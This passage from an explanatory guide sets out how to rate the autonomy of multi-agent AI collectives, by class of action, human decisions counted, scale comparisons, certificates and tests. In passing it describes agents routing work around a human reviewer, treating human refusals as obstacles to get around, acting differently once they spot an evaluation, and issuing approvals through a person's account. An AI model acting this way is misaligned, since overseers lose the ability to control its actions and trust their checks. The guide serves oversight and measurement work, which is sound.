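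If approval from either the colleague or the AI reviewer is enough, a change that the AI reviewer has approved will go ahead whatever the colleague thinks. The colleague decides only the changes that the AI reviewer has refused. If it refused eight out of 100, the rater should count eight human decisions instead of 100, although the colleague has done just as much reading.

Written rules may not match what the team does, so the rater should also examine finished work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends testing whether people can reconstruct responsibility after an incident. A rater could take 20 merges from the previous month and ask the engineer and the colleague separately who decided each one, what that person had seen and whether a refusal would have stopped the merge. The rater could then compare their answers with the logs.

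## Assigning the rating and stating it

Once a rater has the oversight map, the counts and the test results, the rule for the collective rating is short. For each class of consequential action, find the route to effect that needs the least human involvement, and rate that route. A route to effect is a series of steps by which an action can actually happen. For a merge in arrangement B, one route runs from a coder through the AI reviewer to the shared code. Higher levels on Feng and colleagues' scale mean less human involvement, so the level of a class is the highest level among its routes:

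level(class) = max level(route), taken over every route by which an action of that class can happen.

The rater applies the rule in four steps:

1. List the classes of action that could do serious harm or that people would struggle to undo.
2. List every route for each class, including unofficial ones, such as a merge credential that an agent could use directly.
3. On each route, cross out approvals by AI, approvals by people whom the agents can bypass, and approvals by people who rarely stop planted errors.
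4. Rate the route with the least human involvement left.

The level depends on whether an action needs the engineer. The reviewer chooses to pass six of B's 400 weekly merges to the engineer, but no merge needs the engineer, so merges are at level 5. Releases are at level 4 because none can happen without the engineer's approval.

The rule separates a collective that must ask a person about every merge from one that need not ask about any. On a plain reading of the scale, both would be at level 4, as would B's merges, because a person answers whenever the agents ask. Some systems move up under the rule. Codex with Auto-review goes from level 4 to level 5 for the scripts and network calls that the reviewing agent can release alone. Operating other apps stays at level 4 because those requests still go to the user. Anything that only a person can unblock also stays at level 4, such as a login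 that needs a password the agent doesn't have.

A company could try to lower its rating by choosing convenient classes, so the agents must not be able to change what falls into each class. Changes to the customer database form a separate class at level 4 if software sends every one of them to the engineer, but not if the reviewer decides which are sensitive enough to send.

A route that agents can use without anyone's agreement sets the level for the whole class, even if they rarely use it, because the level shows what they could do next week without that agreement. If agents merge 399 changes with the engineer's approval and one without, the class is rated level 5. That may seem exaggerated, but the count of human decisions partly addresses this by showing how often people decide. An emergency route that only a person can open doesn't raise the level.

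Another reason to rate classes of work separately is that agents' autonomy can vary between them. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about building an AI model with the help of agents, nine core contributors rated the agents' autonomy in 11 kinds of task. They put deployment and running experiments at the fourth of five levels but designing the model's architecture at the second, so the paper recommends describing autonomy task by task. Interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the same variation within single organizations. At one of them, language models write code and review other models' code, but people keep control of the architecture.

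Averaging the member ratings would hide the difference between A and B. In both arrangements, the planner and the three coders are at level 4 because each needs approval for its consequential actions, and the reviewer is at level 5 because nobody has to approve its reviews. The average is therefore 4.2 in both, although the engineer decides 400 merges a week in A and six in B. The average misses this difference because member ratings don't show which overseers are people. Adding five coders at level 4 would lower the average to 4.1 without changing how much people decide.

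### Scales with a level for groups

Several published scales have a separate level for groups of agents, but that level mostly measures how many agents there are and how well they work together, rather than how independent they are from humans. A rater therefore can't simply use one of these scales to rate a collective's autonomy.

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes levels L0 to L4 for coding agents. At L2, an agent edits code and hands it back without approval for each step, and a person reviews only work whose proof is missing or in dispute. At L3, called "multi-agent autonomy", agents build on one another's work and a person samples audits. At L4, agents merge and deploy within a policy that a person sets. The human role shrinks from one level to the next, so the scale partly measures what a rater wants to measure. But arrangement A doesn't fit any level, because its agents build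 on one another's work, as at L3, while its engineer reviews every merge, which is more than the person does at L2. L4 also doesn't require a group, since a single agent that merged and deployed alone would qualify.

The evidence Khan and Kumar K S require for each level is more useful than the levels themselves. An agent reaches L3 only if at least 95% of the tasks it marks as complete have independent proof, meaning a check ran after the last edit. In 45 real sessions by one developer, 42.2% of the tasks marked as complete had this proof. A rater could use this measure for the finding on internal oversight, but Khan and Kumar K S's prototype recorded only whether a check ran, not whether the code passed it.

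*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) includes a level A4, at which an agent may act and also delegate limited authority to subordinates. An agent can delegate and still depend on people. In arrangement A, the planner delegates to the coders all week, but nothing reaches the shared code without the engineer. The lower level A2 accepts either human approval or an equivalent confirmation from outside the agent, so an AI reviewer might satisfy it. Shajari doesn't present these levels as universal. The paper also describes an agent's authority in more detail, with separate entries for its autonomy level, its right to delegate and the human approvals it needs, and this description suits a collective much better than A4 does.

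*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer. It keeps an older scale that ends in multi-agent systems and swarms, but defines each level by the rights a system exercises without a human involved at the moment of action. Systems gain the right to act at level four and the right to delegate at level five. Arrangement A doesn't fit this order, because its planner delegates freely but its agents can't merge or release anything alone.

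*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) makes the clearest argument for separating the two measurements. Osmani observes that most debates about autonomy confuse how far one agent may go by itself with how well somebody coordinates many agents. The essay puts these on two axes, agency and orchestration, but its six levels combine them again. At level 3, one agent pursues a goal until it meets a stopping condition. At level 4, several agents work in parallel, and at level 5, a manager agent dispatches the others and calls people only for exceptions. Ten agents that each wait for a person's approval could therefore rank above one agent that works alone all night. Osmani also presents Codex's Auto-review as a remedy for approval fatigue at level 1, where an agent asks before doing anything consequential. Replacing human reviewers with an automated one can thus remove nearly all human approvals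 without changing the system's level.

The confusion is older than language models. In 2002, a team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory set out to find ways of measuring autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The upper levels of the laboratory's Autonomous Control Levels, which Clough described that year, depend on how well a group of aircraft coordinates. Coordination is a sensible measure of engineering progress but a poor measure of human control, because a group could coordinate perfectly and still need a person's permission for every strike.

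A better precedent appeared a year later. In *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2003) described autonomy in three tiers, for a subsystem, a system and a system of systems. Within each tier, they treated human involvement as a separate factor from the complexity of the task and of the environment. A group thus gets its own tier, but not automatically a higher autonomy rating. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* makes the underlying point that the command relationship between human and machine varies independently of the machine's complexity. Fifty agents are more complicated than five, but people may decide the same things in both cases.

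### Arrangements A, B and C in full

A full rating also needs a finding on the AI reviewer and one on each human approver. The following test results are invented for the example:

- The AI reviewer catches 88 of 100 faults that the engineer wrote and 64 of 100 past mistakes by the coders. It refuses 10 of 200 correct changes.
- The engineer catches 12 of 20 faulty merges in A, and 8 of 10 faulty releases in every arrangement.
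- The colleague in C catches 14 of 20 faulty merges.
- The rater counts a person's approvals as human decisions if that person catches at least half of the planted faults.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Five AI agents; the engineer is outside | Same as A | Five AI agents and the colleague; the engineer is outside |
| Level for releases | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Level for merges | 4 | 5 | 5 |
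| Human decisions per 1,000 actions | 20.5 | 0.8 | 0.8, or 5.8 if every human choice counts |
| Planner's member rating | 4 | 4 | 4 for releases, 5 for assigning reviews |
| Coders' member rating | 4, relative to the engineer | 4, relative to the reviewer | 4, relative to the reviewer or the colleague |
| Reviewer's member rating | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Internal oversight (assumed) | Catches 64% of the coders' mistakes and sends them back | Catches 64% and blocks them | Same as B, for the merges it reviews |
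| Human approver (assumed) | Engineer catches 60% of faulty merges and 80% of faulty releases | Engineer catches 80% of faulty releases | Same as B; colleague catches 70% of faulty merges |

The table leaves out reading files and running tests because they have no effect beyond the agents' own workspace. No person approves these actions, so they would be at level 5 in all three arrangements. If the tests could write to a live customer database, running them would be consequential and would need a row.

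A's merges are at level 4 even though the engineer approves every one, because the engineer sees only finished changes and has no part in planning them. If the engineer had failed the approver test for merges, the merges would be at level 5.

The findings on oversight show how many mistakes reach the shared code, which the levels can't. In B, 36 of every 100 mistakes by the coders get past the reviewer into the shared code. In A, the engineer also checks the code and misses 40% of those 36, so about 14 get through, provided the engineer's misses are unrelated to the reviewer's. In either arrangement, the engineer could still catch some of the remaining mistakes at release.

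In C, the colleague is the best reviewer of merges, but that doesn't affect the level because the planner can route any merge around the colleague. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes between the authority to carry out a task, to split it up, to start it, and to reconfigure the collaboration itself. The planner's power to reassign reviews is the last kind, and it matters more here than anything the planner does to the code. If ordinary software assigned the colleague's reviews instead, a quarter of merges would be at level 4.

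For a reader who won't study the table, the rater can put the result in a few sentences. For arrangement B they might run like this:

> Five AI agents write and release software toward a goal that an engineer sets each week. They can merge changes without any person's involvement (level 5), though the engineer can undo a merge and switch off all the agents. They can't release anything without the engineer's approval (level 4). People make 0.8 decisions per 1,000 actions. In tests, the AI reviewer caught 64% of the coders' known mistakes and rejected 5% of correct changes, and the engineer caught eight of ten faulty releases.

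### Where level 5 fits badly

The sentence about undoing merges is there because Feng and colleagues' level 5, which leaves people no control but an off switch, doesn't quite describe B's merges. B can merge without the engineer, but the engineer can undo the merges, answer questions about them and refuse the release that contains them. The scale has no level for agents that may act alone while people keep the power to step in.

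*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, has four levels. At the second, each consequential external action needs explicit human approval, which matches merges in A. At the third, an agent carries out a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval and escalates at defined boundaries, which is close to merges in B. A rater who works only with human approvals might prefer this scale. Its drawback is that the fourth level also depends on coordination, since it covers coordinating broader tasks under supervision.

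It seems better to leave merges in B at level 5 and state which powers the engineer keeps. Some would deny that these merges are autonomous at all. A commentary in eVTOL News, a publication about electric aircraft, says that someone who watches with the ability and willingness to intervene is supervising, not just observing, even if they never act, and that a stop button that works in real time is enough. On that view, a level 5 agent with an attentive observer at the off switch isn't autonomous. But the rating would then change whenever the engineer went to sleep, because the agents in B run day and night and go 10.5 hours on average between human decisions.

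Level 5 can also overstate how much control people have, because it assumes a switch that stops the whole collective, and a collective whose agents have several operators may not have one. If the engineer could stop the coders but not the reviewer, changes already waiting for review would still go into the shared code. If nobody can stop the collective, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top grade, at which the principal has no control, would describe it more accurately than level 5 does.

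### One number or a profile

Zheng and colleagues make the best case for keeping a rating simple. At ExxonMobil, lawyers and risk specialists assess autonomy alongside engineers, and a framework that is hard to interpret may be applied inconsistently or ignored. Zheng and colleagues therefore limit their scale to five levels and give each a nickname, from "hands on" to "mind off". The table for A, B and C is already too long by that standard.

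Huang, Messina and colleagues argued in *Autonomy Measures for Robots* that measures of autonomy must cover many dimensions and serve many audiences. The audiences for a collective's rating do need different things.

A regulator has to compare systems and decide whether their human oversight is adequate. The levels by class, the powers people keep, and the test of the human approver are the most useful for this. Member ratings would mostly be a distraction.

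A buyer of the company's software cares about the releases it receives, and A, B and C look alike in that respect because the engineer approves every release in each. The buyer should look more closely at the engineer's catch rate on releases and at how many faults the reviewer lets into the shared code, since the engineer has to find those faults. A buyer who gives the agents access to its own systems, however, needs the levels for every class that touches those systems.

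The operator, here the software company, needs all of it, including the member ratings. Those ratings show which agent stalls when an approver is away, and the findings show where an hour of the engineer's time would help most.

If somebody insists on one number, the least misleading choice is the highest level among the consequential classes, which is 4 for A and 5 for B and C. It can overstate how autonomous a collective usually is, but it won't leave out a class of action that happens without people. However, B would get the same number as a collective that also released software unattended. Some companies would also like a high number, and Osmani warns of "autonomy as status", in which teams treat a higher level as proof of ability and let their agents run further than their checks can support. Listing the level for each class ("releases 4, merges 5") distinguishes B from the collective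 that releases software unattended and takes only one line, so there is little reason to shorten it further.

### Certificates and the replaced approver

Feng and colleagues propose using an "autonomy certificate" to state a rating formally. A developer gives an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It runs private tests and, if the results support the case, issues a certificate that other developers and agents can read. The certificate applies to a particular operating environment and a particular set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools. If either changes, the certificate may no longer be valid, in which case the developer has to renew it.

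Suppose a coding agent has a level 4 certificate and a person approves its risky commands. The company then replaces that person with an AI reviewer. The coding agent's model, prompts and tools stay the same. Its environment also seems to stay the same, because in Feng and colleagues' main example the environment is the computer the user and agent share, including its files, browser and terminal, but not the user. On that reading, the agent keeps its certificate even though no person approves its risky commands anymore.

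The coding agent would pass at level 4 again even if a strict certifier counted the new reviewer as a change of environment and required renewal. The agent still asks for the same approvals at the same points, and the scale allows the user to be an AI. The renewal rule covers changes in how the agent interacts with its overseer, and here only the overseer has changed.

If the certificate instead covers the pair, the reviewer's model and prompts are part of the technical specifications, so adding the reviewer clearly requires renewal. With a person as the user, the pair is at level 5 for every command the reviewer can release alone. The company can therefore choose its level by choosing what to submit, much as it could make AI approval look like outside approval by leaving the reviewer outside the boundary.

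To close this gap, a collective's certificate should cover every agent inside the boundary and specify that the user is a human. It should give a level for each class of action and name the post of each person whose approval that level depends on. It should lapse if anything other than a person takes over one of those posts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture that could enforce the lapse. Each sub-agent's credential derives from that of the agent that created it, so revoking one credential also revokes all those below it. If every member's credential derived from the collective's certificate, no member could keep working under a lapsed certificate.

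The certifier also needs a suitable test. In an assisted evaluation, a standby user gives the agent increasing help until it passes. This can take five rounds for an agent at level 1, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects. To test a collective, the tester should run all the agents together, leave the AI reviewers in place as part of the system, and allow only people as standby users. Even then, the result shows how much help the agents need, while the rating depends on which actions they can take without help.

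Two changes would make the evaluation measure that directly. In a test copy of the system, the tester first has every person stay silent and records which consequential actions still happen. In arrangement A, merges and releases both stop. In B, releases stop but merges continue, except any the reviewer insists on escalating. In C, merges continue too, because the planner can move the colleague's reviews to the AI reviewer. Next, the people refuse every request. An action that stops when people are silent but happens after they refuse would show that the agents treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around.

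These tests could be falsely reassuring. As Shajari points out, an agent that can distinguish an evaluation from real work may behave differently in each. The tester should therefore run the silent test long enough for the agents to look for other routes, and compare the outcome with logs from weeks when the engineer was really on holiday.

### When to rate again

A rating describes a collective as it was on a particular day. Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. If a company tests version 17 of an agent's software and then installs version 18, the test is still valid for version 17 but may no longer apply to the agent now at work. After each change, the rater has to redo only the parts of the rating that depended on whatever changed.

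| Change | What the rater repeats |
|---|---|
| An AI or a fixed rule takes over approvals from a person, or a person takes them back | Level for that class and the count of human decisions |
| An agent gets a new tool, credential or permission | List of routes to effect |
| An agent joins or leaves, or gains the power to create other agents | Boundary and oversight map |
| An agent gains or loses the power to assign people's work | Whether those people's choices count |
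| Somebody adds a rule that lets actions through without approval | Routes for the actions it covers |
| The company changes the model or instructions of an author or a reviewer | Planted faults, and a new check for shared blind spots |
| A human approver leaves, or their workload rises sharply | Test of the human approver |
| The agents start work on something with higher stakes | Classes of consequential action, and any test that assumed the old work |

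The last row can apply even when nobody has changed the agents. In Shajari's example, a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets, and a crash then exposes it to conditions the test didn't cover. The right response might be to require human approval again until the company has new evidence.

Agents that rewrite their own memory, skills or prompts are harder to deal with because they can change every day without anyone deciding they should. Shajari suggests several responses, such as reducing the agent's authority until it passes new tests, or letting it keep only the authority that existing evidence still supports. Khan and Kumar K S would demote an agent automatically when a measurement gets worse, for instance if a model upgrade leads it to hand back more work without proof. Automatic demotion works only for what the company measures. Shajari tested the authorization method in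 a simulated trading system where the relevant dependencies were known, and acknowledges that an unobserved change leaves the old authority in force. A collective's rating should therefore also have an expiry date, so that the rater looks again even if nobody has reported a change.

### Common mistakes

Most rating mistakes leave a trace that someone else can look for.

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
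| Giving a member rating as the collective's | The rating stays the same when an AI takes over a person's approvals |
| Averaging member ratings | The rating falls when the company adds agents that ask other agents for permission |
| Leaving an AI reviewer outside the boundary | The statement mentions outside approval but names no person |
| Rating the usual route instead of the one with the least human involvement | The logs contain merges or releases with no human approval |
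| Rating the number of agents | The rating rises with each new agent, though the same person approves the same actions |
| Counting approvals that agents gave through a person's account | The approvals match commands in the agents' transcripts |
| Counting an approval of an earlier version | The released code differs from the code the engineer approved |
| Treating a summary as a review | The approver knows nothing about the change that the agents' summary left out |
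| Lowering the level because a reviewer got better | The rating falls after the company installs a new reviewing model |

Rating a team by its number of agents can overstate its autonomy. Osmani uses the term "fleet cosplay" for dozens of agents running in parallel while a person still coordinates every dependency by hand. Such a team looks highly autonomous but may be at level 2. The opposite error, underrating autonomy, is easier to miss. In what Osmani calls "permission laundering", people tired of approving requests give the agents much broader access than the work requires. The number of requests falls, and a rater who looked only at requests might conclude that the agents had become more cautious. If the number of consequential actions hasn't fallen too, the agents are doing the same things without asking.
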